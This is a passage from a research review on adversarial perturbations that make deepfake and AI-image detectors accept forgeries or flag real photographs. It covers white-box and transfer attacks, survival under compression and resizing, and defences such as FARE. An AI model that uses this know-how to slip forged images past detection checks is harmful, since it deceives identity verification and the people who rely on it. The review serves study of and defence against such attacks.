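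These were mostly general pictures, but detectors built for faces fail too, as the near-perfect success rates of Mamede and colleagues showed. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022) report lower rates in *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*. They attacked five face-forgery detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard repeated-step search, and 60% to 100% of the fakes passed as real. The lower rates are unexpected because their budget, about 25 gray levels, was three times that of Mamede and colleagues.

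The search was probably weak. On one of the five detectors, 77.7% of fakes passed as real after PGD, but 97.1% did after a search that also altered the image's frequencies. Most of the fakes that the detector still caught after PGD were evidently close enough to the threshold for another method to move them across. *MIG-COW* (2026) reports a similar gap for two convolutional detectors, where PGD succeeded 58.31% of the time on average and a variant that accumulates gradients over several steps succeeded 91.00% of the time. An attack can fail simply because the search missed a harmful perturbation that exists, so white-box success rates are lower limits on how vulnerable a detector is.

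Newer detectors don't do noticeably better. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on images from five generators, including two recent ones, VAR and Stable Diffusion 3.5. After two attacks with a budget of 16 gray levels, the detectors caught averages of 1.56% and 0.35% of the fakes, respectively. They caught 2.9% after PGD, and 0.71% after a separate network, trained by Awad and colleagues, altered the fakes in a single pass.

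The detector GramNet seemed more resistant on VAR's images, still catching 17.6% of them under the attack with the 1.56% average. But the 0.35% average covers 20 pairs of detectors and generators, so no pair can have caught more than 7% under that attack. Most of GramNet's apparent resistance was therefore due to the first attack's weaker search.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark of perturbed images computed from seven detectors, found a general lack of robustness to white-box attacks, and the detectors that did best on clean images were not necessarily more robust. Detectors with no trained head have the same problem. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examines detectors that run a picture through part of an image generator and judge the picture by how accurately the output reproduces it. This measure is also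 a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker can use its gradient.

An attacker with access to the detector can therefore usually turn a shifted feature into a wrong verdict. The main reservation is that people can often see changes of 8 or 16 gray levels. Carlini and Farid's result at one gray level is the clearest evidence that an *unnoticeable* change reverses the verdict, but it concerns an older detector.

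### Whether faint evidence makes detectors easier to fool

Object classifiers also fail under white-box attack, but there is reason to expect forgery detectors to do worse. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog requires visible changes to the ears, muzzle and fur. An ideal object classifier could therefore ignore all small changes, as people mostly do.

A forgery detector may not be able to ignore small changes to an image. Suppose a forged picture is a genuine-looking one plus a faint trace u. Subtracting u removes all the evidence of forgery and changes the picture by only ‖u‖. A detector that relies on the trace alone therefore can't both detect the forgery and be stable against changes of that size, however well it is trained.

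*Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of the field, suggests that convolutional networks seem especially easy to attack in forensics, probably because adversarial noise occupies the same high frequencies as the main forensic clues.

In the most direct comparison, Carlini and Farid needed a perturbation over 16 times as large to reduce an ImageNet classifier to chance performance as they did for a ResNet-50 detector with the same architecture and input size. Elsewhere they put the factor at roughly 10. But chance is 50% for a detector with two possible answers and about 0.1% for a classifier with 1,000, so the ImageNet classifier had to fail on nearly every picture, while the detector had to fail on only half of the fakes. The detector's accuracy on fakes fell to 0.1% at a perturbation norm of 0.1, and by that measure the ImageNet classifier needed a perturbation only about three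 times as large.

The comparison also covers only one detector, which may have been fragile partly because it had learned a flaw in its training set. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that fooled it, they saw a regular grid aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training data contained a compression artefact that differed between real and fake images.

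Even a factor of 16 would matter less than it seems, because the ImageNet classifier failed at a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 gray levels (16 × 0.013), which is also invisible. Faint evidence may reduce the change an attacker needs, but that change is already tiny for classifiers that rely on easily visible evidence.

### Whether the evidence really is faint

Several studies suggest that the evidence in CLIP's features isn't faint. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) found that frozen CLIP places real photographs in a compact cluster and most generated images outside it. The paper concludes that the detector responds to a general departure from real images rather than to particular low-level artefacts. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that human and AI-generated paintings separate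 substantially along the directions in which CLIP's features vary most, with no training to tell them apart. Ojha and colleagues give some visual support, though they show only a few examples. Among the images from one newer generator, those whose CLIP features lay closest to ProGAN's fakes looked more obviously fake than those farthest away.

Willi and colleagues tried to identify what such a detector responds to. They described 168 photographic properties, such as sharp or blurry detail, to CLIP in words and scored each picture on them. A classifier given only these 168 scores had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for one given all 1,024 features. The detector tended to give higher fake scores to pictures with clean framing, clear detail and noise-free low light, and lower scores to those that looked like instant film or documentary photographs. No single property had a correlation above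 about 0.33 with the score, so the evidence seems to consist of many overlapping cues. Willi and colleagues point out that these correlations don't prove that the detector uses those cues.

De Rosa and colleagues' frequency measurements are consistent with this. Perturbations against convolutional detectors were strongest at medium and high frequencies, where fine texture lies, while those against CLIP-based detectors were strongest at medium and low frequencies. When the researchers filtered fine detail out of test images, a CLIP-based detector needed a narrower range of frequencies to reach its best performance than a comparable convolutional detector, which relied heavily on finer detail.

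But these studies used paintings, general photographs and wholly synthetic images. A face swap leaves most of the image genuine, so composition and lighting provide little evidence of forgery. Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP represents the traces of face forgery only in its many weak directions, where identity and background obscure them. The near-chance accuracy of untuned CLIP on face datasets fits this view. The argument that the evidence is faint is therefore stronger for local face forgeries than for wholly synthetic images.

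Strong evidence in an image doesn't protect a detector from white-box attack. De Rosa and colleagues' perturbations fooled CLIP-based detectors every time. A cue that is obvious to a person can still reach the detector's head as numbers that small pixel changes can alter.

### When tuning concentrates the evidence

Training for forgery detection may also leave the evidence in only a few directions of the features. In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the variation in CLIP's features on face data after different kinds of tuning. One kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains small additions to the encoder's weights. Another, their own method, Effort, freezes the main part of each weight matrix and adjusts only the remainder.

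| Tuning of CLIP | Directions for 90% of the variation | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | – |
| Effort | 159 | 95.6% |
| LoRA | 137 | 89.4% |
| All parameters | 57 | 85.7% |

In Xception, which has no such general-purpose features to preserve, two directions captured essentially all of the variation. Shuai and colleagues also found that only a few directions explained most of the variation in the patch features of a CLIP encoder fully tuned on FaceForensics++.

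They then tested whether the concentrated evidence was reliable. They sorted patches into 64 groups by their features and measured how much a patch's group revealed about whether its picture was forged. The tuned encoder scored 0.518 out of a maximum of 0.693 on FaceForensics++, but only between 0.175 and 0.209 on three other datasets. Much of what the encoder had learned was therefore specific to its training data.

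A detector that relies on a few narrow cues should be easier to fool, since an attacker has fewer cues to cancel. An attacker who has only the encoder could also benefit if most of the variation in the detector's features separates real from fake, because an untargeted feature shift then seems more likely to have a large component along the head's direction. In untuned CLIP, where identity and background account for most of the variation, more of the shift would probably fall along directions that don't affect the verdict.

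This probably makes little difference, because a linear head uses a single direction whether the features vary along 57 directions or 160. Yan and colleagues also plotted Xception's "real" and "fake" scores against each other and took the resulting straight line as confirmation that the network classifies along one dimension. But almost any two-class detector should produce such a line, because the usual training loss pushes the two scores in equal and opposite directions.

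Variation among pictures is also different from sensitivity to small pixel changes. Features can differ greatly between real and forged faces along a direction that tiny perturbations hardly affect. Tuning that moves real and fake features farther apart may increase the margin along with the sensitivity. None of these studies made the relevant measurement, which would compare ‖Jᵀw‖ with the margin before and after tuning.

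*When Stillness Looks Fake* comes closer, because it measures how much the main directions contribute to a score difference that arises from a bias related to a speaker's mouth movements. Across eight detectors, the directions that explain 99% of the variation on FaceForensics++ accounted for 97% to 107% of that difference. A figure can exceed 100% if the other directions contribute with the opposite sign. This shows that the heads rely mainly on dominant directions, although it may well take many directions to explain 99% of the variation.

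De Rosa and colleagues' results offer an indirect test, since two of their CLIP-based detectors had frozen encoders and two had fully tuned ones. The tailored attacks succeeded every time on all four. If spreading the evidence over more directions gives any protection, it was too weak to show at a root-mean-square change of about 4 gray levels. Smaller perturbations might reveal a difference.

### Fakes that pass and photographs that get flagged

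A perturbation can also make a detector flag a real photograph as fake, which could help someone discredit genuine evidence. Many studies don't measure this error. Jia et al. and Awad et al. measured only fakes that passed as real, and the usual attack success rate for detectors counts only forgeries.

The two errors have separate margins, and moving the threshold widens one while narrowing the other. In the earlier example, suppose a real photograph scores −3. With the threshold at 0, a shift of just over 0.3 is enough to reverse either verdict. If the threshold is lowered to −1, the forgery needs a shift of more than 0.4 to pass, but the photograph needs only 0.2 to be flagged.

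Carlini and Farid found it harder to make a detector flag real photographs than to make it pass fakes. They had to flip bits in just under 7% of the pixels to get half of the photographs flagged, compared with 1% to get half of the fakes through. They found this "somewhat surprising", but later work suggests an explanation. Ojha and colleagues found that the same type of detector recognises the traces of the fakes it trained on and treats everything else as real. Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Xception, which learned the fakes in its training set within a few iterations, while its loss on real faces was still about 100 times higher. A fake can therefore pass as real just by losing its familiar traces, whereas a photograph has to acquire such traces to be flagged, which presumably takes a more specific change.

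*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) counts the two errors separately for a ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion images. It used PGD on 8,000 fakes and 8,000 photographs:

| Budget (gray levels) | Fakes that passed as real | Photographs flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 7,937 | 2,391 |
| 7.7 | 7,993 | 1,562 |
| 12.8 | 8,000 | 1,508 |

Nearly every fake passed, but fewer than a third of the photographs were flagged as fake. The last column can't show the true extent of the vulnerability. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. The search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. The counts also include any pictures that the network got wrong before the attack.

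De Rosa and colleagues' result suggests that the asymmetry disappears once the attack is strong enough. Their success rate combines real and generated images, so a rate of 100% means every attack worked in both directions. However, when they computed perturbations on one type of detector and tried them on the other, convolutional detectors were more likely to let fakes through, while CLIP-based ones were more likely to flag real photographs, but only at strengths that visibly damaged the picture.

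## Unknown detectors and processed images

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients on the target detector, and the perturbed image reaches that detector with its pixel values intact. A forger rarely has these advantages, because companies can keep their detectors private and websites compress and shrink uploaded images. If either obstacle reliably defeated the perturbation, the weakness would matter much less outside the laboratory.

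### Attacks computed on another detector

An attacker who doesn't have the target detector can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, another model they have, and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this effect, where a perturbation made for one model also works on another, transfer. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it in object classifiers in 2013.

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020), an early test on face-forgery detectors, used four detectors from the three leading entries to the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a face-swap detection competition, and perturbed 100 forged and 100 genuine videos. A perturbation always reversed the verdict of the detector used to compute it. It worked on the other three detectors for 12% to 94% of videos, with an average of 38%. The direction of transfer mattered a lot. Perturbations computed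 on one entry's detector fooled the winning entry's detector 94% of the time, while those computed on an Xception network fooled it only 13% of the time.

A version of the attack designed to transfer raised the average to 61%. The largest pixel change also rose, from about 2.0 to 3.4 gray levels on average, which may explain part of the gain. Neekhara and colleagues attributed the failures partly to differences in how the detectors find, crop and resize faces. But the detectors differed in several ways at once, so the experiment couldn't show which differences mattered.

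### A controlled test with 60 detectors

Mamede and colleagues varied these properties separately. As backbones, they used three convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three vision transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). They pretrained one version of each backbone on ImageNet's labelled photographs and another on face recognition. They then trained a separate copy of each version on each of five sets of forgeries from DF40, one for each of the four families of face forgery and one that combined all four. This gave 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 detectors.

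They took 2,000 forged images, divided evenly among the four families, and perturbed each one against every detector with a limit of 8 gray levels. They used both AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and CW-EOT, which searches for perturbations that still work when the picture changes slightly. They then tested the resulting 240,000 perturbed images on all the detectors.

AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded almost every time on the detector used to compute the perturbation. On the other 59 detectors, their average success rates were 7.21% and 19.52%, respectively. An attacker who picked one of these detectors at random as a surrogate for an unknown detector would therefore usually fail.

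To find out what makes a good surrogate, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that matched in other respects. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they held the pretraining and training data of both surrogate and target fixed, then compared pairs that had the same backbone with pairs that didn't. The table gives the average increase in attack success rate, in percentage points:

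| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training forgeries | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type (convolutional network or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, and the main effects kept the same order when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set. The researchers suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond to similar pixel changes, that detectors trained on the same data learn similar cues, and that the two procedures exploit these similarities to different degrees. They didn't measure gradients or features, so this explanation is untested.

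An attacker who knows how the target was pretrained can do much better than the average. With CW-EOT, the success rate was 33% when both detectors were pretrained on face recognition and 27% when both were pretrained on ImageNet, but only 6% or 12% when their pretraining differed. Shared training data may also help explain why attacks transferred so often among the four competition detectors, which learned from the same collection of videos.

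Many of the 60 detectors were weak. Their average AUC was 0.753 on the full mixture of forgeries, although detectors trained on a single family averaged 0.931 on that family. A weak detector may catch many forgeries only by a narrow margin, which would make its verdicts easier to reverse. Each design was also trained only once, so some differences between individual detectors may be due to chance.

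### The best of 60 attempts

Different surrogates succeed on different images, which an average over surrogates can hide. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted how many forgeries had at least one perturbed version that passed as real. With all 59 other detectors available as surrogates, an average of 96.37% did.

They then excluded every surrogate that shared the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's forgeries. The average fell to 64.48%. CW-EOT accounted for nearly all of that average, reaching 62.59% alone, while AutoAttack reached 29.71%.

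For most targets, this stricter test left 30 surrogates and two procedures, or 60 perturbed versions of each image. Targets trained on all four families had 80. An image counted as a success if any version passed. An attacker who can't see the target's verdicts has to choose one version without knowing which, if any, will pass. If each version had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one of the 60 would pass 70% of the time, but the attacker would succeed only 2% of the time. The real chances were neither equal nor independent, but a high figure for the best version can still coexist with a low chance for any single attempt. The 64.48% is therefore an upper bound for an attacker without feedback who uses one of these versions.

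A different surrogate or a better procedure could do more damage, so the result isn't an upper bound on every possible attack. The exclusions could also have been stricter, because half of the remaining surrogates had the same kind of pretraining as the target, the similarity that helped CW-EOT most.

The 64.48% result is realistic for an attacker who can submit pictures and see the verdicts, because they can try the versions one by one. Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping the model and its training data secret isn't enough against such an attacker.

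Some attackers could also see the detector's scores and use them to estimate the gradient without a surrogate. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Adversarial Deepfakes* to get about 95% of forged video frames past an Xception detector. The attack took an average of 985 submissions per frame, and the largest pixel change averaged about 11 gray levels, which people can often see. A service could make this attack much harder by limiting submissions and hiding its scores.

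### Public encoders as a common weak point

Mamede and colleagues take the effect of shared pretraining as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining. If they are right, anyone can download a useful surrogate, because most detectors start from a public pretrained model.

Their evidence for this is somewhat indirect. The pretraining figure averages 870 comparisons, and in 750 of them the surrogate and the target had different backbones. Those pairs had learned from the same kind of images and task but couldn't have started from the same parameters. All 60 detectors were fully fine-tuned, and none used CLIP or DINO. The public CLIP should be a closer surrogate for a lightly tuned detector such as GenD. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* found that shifting the features of a shared public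 encoder misleads detectors built on it, even when the attacker has no access to the detectors.

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, show how much the encoder can matter. They tested two CLIP-based detectors and two convolutional ones on general pictures, with a budget of 8 gray levels. One of the CLIP-based detectors was UnivFD, Ojha and colleagues' frozen CLIP with a linear head. Its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.180 when the surrogate was the other CLIP-based detector, but only to 0.805 or 0.775 when the surrogate was convolutional. This fits De Rosa and colleagues' finding of weak transfer between the two types.

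A common encoder may not be enough for perturbations to transfer between detectors. Willi and colleagues found that heads trained on different generators can rely on different directions in the features. All four detectors in this test were trained on images from the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which probably helped the perturbations transfer.

Perturbations can also transfer strongly between detectors that do not share an encoder. Those computed on Corvi, one of the two convolutional detectors, lowered the other's AUC from 0.856 to 0.007. Perturbations computed on the other detector lowered Corvi's AUC only from 0.854 to 0.764.

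An attacker can also compute a single perturbation on several surrogates together, so they don't have to guess which one resembles the target. When Mavali and colleagues did this with three of the detectors and tested the fourth, their strongest attack reduced the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.02 or less without any feedback from the target. In the 60-detector study, every perturbation came from one surrogate, so the low average success rates there don't show that unknown detectors are safe.

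However, the AUC figures overstate what a forger could achieve, because the researchers also perturbed real photographs to make them look fake, and a forger normally controls only the forgeries.

Their test of HIVE, a commercial detection service whose workings are not public, shows the difference clearly. On 200 images, perturbations of up to 8 gray levels lowered its AUC from 0.989 to 0.766. At a threshold that flags 5% of real images, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30%. But Mavali and colleagues also give separate results for half of the images, using HIVE's recommended threshold. On that half, HIVE still caught 82% of the perturbed fakes but classified only 69.4% of the perturbed real photographs as real, so the attack was better at discrediting real photographs than at hiding fakes. The company confirmed the results.

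### What processing does to a fine pattern

Even a perturbation that would fool the target detector may not reach it intact, because most images are rounded, compressed, resized or cropped first.

**Rounding.** Saving a picture in 8-bit format rounds each pixel value to a whole number, so a change from 120 to 120.3 disappears and a change from 120 to 120.6 becomes a change to 121. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affects an attack that changes values by 10% of the full range, but does matter for much smaller changes. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes are the most vulnerable, because rounding can move the picture back across it. Rounding is a minor obstacle for an attack with a budget of 8 gray levels.

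JPEG compression converts blocks of the image into frequency components, as *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. Each block has 8 × 8 pixels, and its 64 components range from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. JPEG then divides each component's strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine detail, which people see less well. In the standard table for brightness, the steps range from 10 to 121 at quality 50 and from about 3 to 36 at quality 85.

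Suppose the step is 20 and a perturbation adds 6 to a component. What happens next depends on the component's original strength:

| Original strength | Stored without the perturbation | Stored with it | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 108 | 100 | 120 | 20 |

In the last row, compression more than triples the change. *Feature Distillation* (2018) describes how rounding can remove a perturbation smaller than the step, but can also introduce an error larger than the perturbation. If the original strengths were spread evenly, 30% of them would jump by a full step of 20, so the average change would still be 6. But fine components in smooth areas such as skin start close to zero, as in the first row, so compression removes the perturbation almost completely there.

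Early experiments on object classifiers fit this account. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression could reverse small perturbations but not larger ones, although even the largest it tested were barely visible. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), stronger compression reduced the attacks' success up to a point, after which their success rose again.

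**Resizing.** Shrinking a picture removes fine patterns from a perturbation but leaves broad ones. When a program halves the width and height, each new pixel is roughly the average of a 2 × 2 square, so a checkerboard of +8 and −8 gray levels averages to zero. If the signs are random, the root-mean-square change falls from 8 to 4. If all four pixels in each square change by 8 gray levels in the same direction, the full change remains.

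The four competition detectors used three different programs to find the face before cropping it. If the target's program crops a few pixels away from where the surrogate's did, the perturbation lands on different pixels of the encoder's input. If the perturbation alternates in sign from one pixel to the next, a one-pixel shift reverses every sign.

A processed forgery may carry a weaker perturbation, but the detector also has less evidence that it is a forgery.

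### Tests on compressed and resized images

Hussain and colleagues measured the effect of compression on forged videos from FaceForensics++. With full access to an Xception detector, they got 99.85% of uncompressed frames past it. When they saved each frame as a JPEG, the rate fell to 58.46%. On MesoNet, a smaller convolutional detector, it fell only from 98.15% to 92.72%.

The effect also depended on the forgery method. After compression, Xception accepted as real 95% of the perturbed frames made with NeuralTextures, a re-enactment method, but only 43% to 53% of those made with the other three methods. Xception had also been least accurate on NeuralTextures before the attack.

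They then designed an attack to withstand processing, and 98.23% of frames passed Xception after compression. Much of this improvement came from larger perturbations, whose maximum pixel change averaged 3.3 gray levels instead of about 1. When the maximum change was about 2 gray levels for both attacks, the ordinary one succeeded on 74.69% of compressed frames and the redesigned one on 84.96%. Doubling the ordinary perturbation thus added 16 percentage points, and the better design added another 10.

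The redesigned attack also worked after the kind of video compression common online. At the strongest setting described, Xception classified 80% of the frames as real and MesoNet 90%. All these figures come from attacks with full access to the detector, so they show that the attack can survive processing, but not that it works on unknown detectors.

Mavali and colleagues tested both objections together. They simulated two levels of processing. The medium level, meant to resemble ordinary social media, shrinks pictures to 75% of their size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. The high level stands for repeated or unusually harsh processing, with blur, shrinking to 50%, compression at quality 20 and added noise. In every case, the attacker had no access to the target. The table gives AUCs:

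| | Unprocessed | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four detectors, no attack | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Average, one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Average, strongest attack | 0.00–0.02 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.28–0.44 |
| UnivFD, no attack | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| UnivFD, strongest attack | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.479 |

The ranges reflect differences between the paper's summary table and its detailed results for each dataset. The figures for UnivFD are the same in both.

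Processing weakens the perturbations. With a single surrogate, medium processing raised the average AUC from 0.488 to 0.576, while the AUC on unperturbed images fell. But processing hardly helped against the strongest attack. After medium processing, UnivFD, which is robust to ordinary image damage, still ranked nearly all the perturbed fakes as more genuine than the perturbed photographs. After high processing, its AUC was slightly below chance on perturbed images but 0.897 on unperturbed ones.

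Processing did more to weaken a perturbation that has to work on every picture. Under that attack, UnivFD's AUC rose from 0.286 on unprocessed pictures to 0.794 after medium processing.

Mavali and colleagues used a simulation because tests on live platforms would generally break the platforms' terms of service and be hard to reproduce. To judge how realistic it is, one can compare it with measurements by Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, who uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again:

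| Platform | JPEG quality | Average PSNR | Shrinks pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61–92 | 36.2 dB | wider than 720 pixels |
| X | 87 | 39.3 dB | wider than 1,200 pixels |
| Telegram | 85 | 37.1 dB | taller than 800 pixels |

All three platforms compressed pictures less than the medium simulation did, and X did not compress or resize pictures of up to 768 × 768 pixels. A single upload may therefore remove less of a perturbation than the medium simulation does, unless the platform shrinks the picture a lot.

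Pictures that spread widely go through more processing. For a dataset of real and AI-generated images, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 pictures through messaging and social platforms two to six times each, to imitate private messages, limited forwarding and viral news. It also included photographs of pictures shown on a screen, which can distort their colours and geometry. Such processing probably damages a perturbation more than one upload does, and perhaps more than the high simulation does.

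The simulation used general pictures, which the detectors judged without first cropping a face. The two older studies included face cropping, but their detectors were convolutional networks. The evidence against the processing objection is therefore stronger for detectors of AI-generated images in general than for the CLIP-based face-forgery detectors now in use.

### Whether anyone has used such attacks

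There seems to be no publicly documented case of a forger using a computed perturbation to get a fake face past a detector. The fake portrait of Andrew Walz was on Twitter, but Carlini and Farid added the perturbation in their own experiment.

Criminals do use forged faces. Mavali and colleagues cite an FBI figure of nearly $893 million in reported losses from AI-related complaints in 2025, and note that scammers use fake profiles, forged identity documents and realistic videos of people their victims know. But these reports concern convincing fakes, and the total also includes scams without images, such as those that use cloned voices.

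In the closest documented case, security testers at iProov, a company that sells identity verification, got past a mobile identity check by injecting a deepfake. iProov (2025) announced in December that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had included their case study. The test was authorised, and iProov has a commercial interest in the problem. The announcement describes an injected deepfake, not a perturbation computed to fool a detector.

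The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists better face swaps and injection attacks among five trends expected to increase the risk to identity checks. Perturbations designed to fool detectors are not on the list.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. If a perturbed forgery passes as real, people may have no reason to examine it, and an investigator who later recognises the forgery might be unable to tell why the detector missed it. Forgers may also have little need for perturbations at present, since a new generator can be enough to get past an existing detector.

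## Making the features less sensitive

Secrecy and image processing give detectors only limited protection, so some researchers have changed the detectors themselves. They either retrain the encoder so that small pixel changes move its features less, or give the head extra features that an attack is less likely to affect.

Both kinds of defence need to be tested against an attacker who has the defended detector and computes new perturbations on it. Perturbations computed on the original detector may fail on the defended one just because the gradients have changed, much as perturbations often fail to transfer between two undefended detectors. Many published results come only from tests with perturbations computed on the original detector, which are easier to withstand.

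### An encoder that keeps its original features

The most common defence is adversarial training. Each training step searches for a harmful perturbation of each picture, within a size limit, and trains the network to give the perturbed picture the correct label. An earlier method, TeCoA, applied this to CLIP by training it to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with short captions naming their classes.

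In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks of TeCoA. It considers only the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the features of other subjects. It also compares features by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so the lengths can drift and disrupt programs that use the raw features.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It starts with a copy φ of the original encoder φ₀ and trains the copy to make this loss small, summed over the training pictures:

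L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a clean picture and z is a perturbed version of it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. In the inner step, the encoder φ stays fixed. PGD takes ten steps to look for the perturbed picture z whose features lie farthest from φ₀(x).
2. In the outer step, z stays fixed. Training adjusts the parameters of φ slightly to bring φ(z) closer to φ₀(x).

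The inner search must restart for each batch of pictures because the updated encoder is sensitive to different patterns. When training begins, φ and φ₀ are identical, so the search needs a slightly random start.

Comparing φ(z) with φ₀(x) rather than φ(x) prevents the encoder from reducing the loss to zero by giving every picture the same features. A small loss also keeps the features of clean pictures close to the originals, because z = x is within the budget. The score that an existing linear head with weights w gives a clean picture then changes by at most ‖w‖‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖, so the head may not need retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound for CLIP's comparisons of pictures with captions.

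They trained two versions, called FARE-2 and FARE-4 here, with perturbations of up to 2 and 4 gray levels. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The effect was measured by perturbing pictures by up to 4 gray levels and computing the squared distance between their features and the original CLIP's features for the clean pictures. The average was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 103.9 for FARE-2 and 81.9 for FARE-4. Taking square roots makes the distances for the two FARE encoders about a third of CLIP's. Part of the remaining distance comes from the retraining itself, which moved the features of clean pictures by an average squared distance of 32.7 for FARE-2 and 47.6 for FARE-4.

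Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, with each encoder in place. Perturbations of up to 4 gray levels cut its caption score from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original CLIP, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE-4. Using FARE-4 lowered the clean score by 11%, and the attack still cut the remaining score by 60%. TeCoA scored lower than FARE-4 both before the attack (88.3) and after it (35.3). However, FARE-4 fully resisted attacks that tried to make the model produce a particular text, which is harder than spoiling the caption.

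### The retrained encoder in a forgery detector

Mavali and colleagues tested whether this protection carries over to detecting AI-generated images. They replaced UnivFD's frozen CLIP encoder with FARE-2 or FARE-4, then trained a new linear head on the same data as before, without any perturbed images. The resulting detectors are UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4.

The table shows results for unprocessed pictures before and after the strongest of the five attacks, limited to 8 gray levels. Half the pictures were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

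| | UnivFD | UnivFD-R2 | UnivFD-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, clean | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| AUC, attacked | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Accuracy, clean | 80.9% | 82.7% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy, attacked | 3.1% | 56.9% | 65.9% |
| Fakes caught at 5% false alarms, clean | 65.9% | 62.4% | 54.4% |
| Fakes caught at 5% false alarms, attacked | 0.0% | 16.9% | 29.7% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives somewhat higher attacked AUCs, 0.689 for R2 and 0.757 for R4.

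The improvement is large, considering that UnivFD ranked almost every perturbed picture the wrong way round. But UnivFD-R4 still isn't a good detector under attack. At a threshold that flags 5% of real pictures, it misses 70% of the perturbed fakes.

Image processing now helps the defender a little. After the medium level of processing, which is meant to resemble social media's, UnivFD-R4 had an AUC of 0.772 under the same attack, compared with 0.060 for UnivFD.

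Mavali and colleagues don't say whether they computed new perturbations on the retrained encoders, but one result suggests that they didn't. PGD lowered UnivFD's AUC to 0.001 in this experiment, while the best single surrogate had lowered it only to 0.180, so they probably computed these perturbations on UnivFD itself. On UnivFD-R4, PGD lowered the AUC only from 0.844 to 0.765. An attack computed on UnivFD-R4 would probably have lowered it much further, because the budget was twice the one used to train FARE-4, and LLaVA's captions got much worse even at 4 gray levels.

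The 0.722 is therefore best understood as resistance to perturbations computed on other detectors. Even that resistance may not last, because Schlarmann and colleagues have published their encoders, and a realistic test would include them among the attacker's surrogates. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations computed on robust encoders transfer more widely to other models that describe pictures.

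### What adversarial training does to the Jacobian

FARE shortens feature shifts, but this doesn't necessarily make the encoder easier to predict. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a series of ResNet-50 encoders adversarially trained with different Euclidean budgets, equivalent to root-mean-square changes of about 0.02 to 3.3 gray levels. Across these budgets, the mean squared shift that the Jacobian predicts for random perturbations fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the predicted length fell by a factor of about 41.

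Adversarial training didn't widen the range over which the prediction holds. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, about the same as without it. Beyond that range, the features moved much farther than predicted. At the largest training budget, the squared shift peaked at 658 times the predicted value, compared with 2.6 times without adversarial training. At the higher peak, the features moved about 26 times as far as predicted.

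The peak also moved from 3.7 gray levels to 37, where the noise is very visible. At that size, the actual shift is still about 60% of the length predicted by the Jacobian of the encoder with the smallest training budget. The 41-fold reduction therefore applies only to very small perturbations.

The factor of 1,700 also compares raw distances, which shrink if an encoder scales down all its features. A small Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and the defender still has to test it by running the attack at the relevant perturbation budget.

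### When stability removes the evidence

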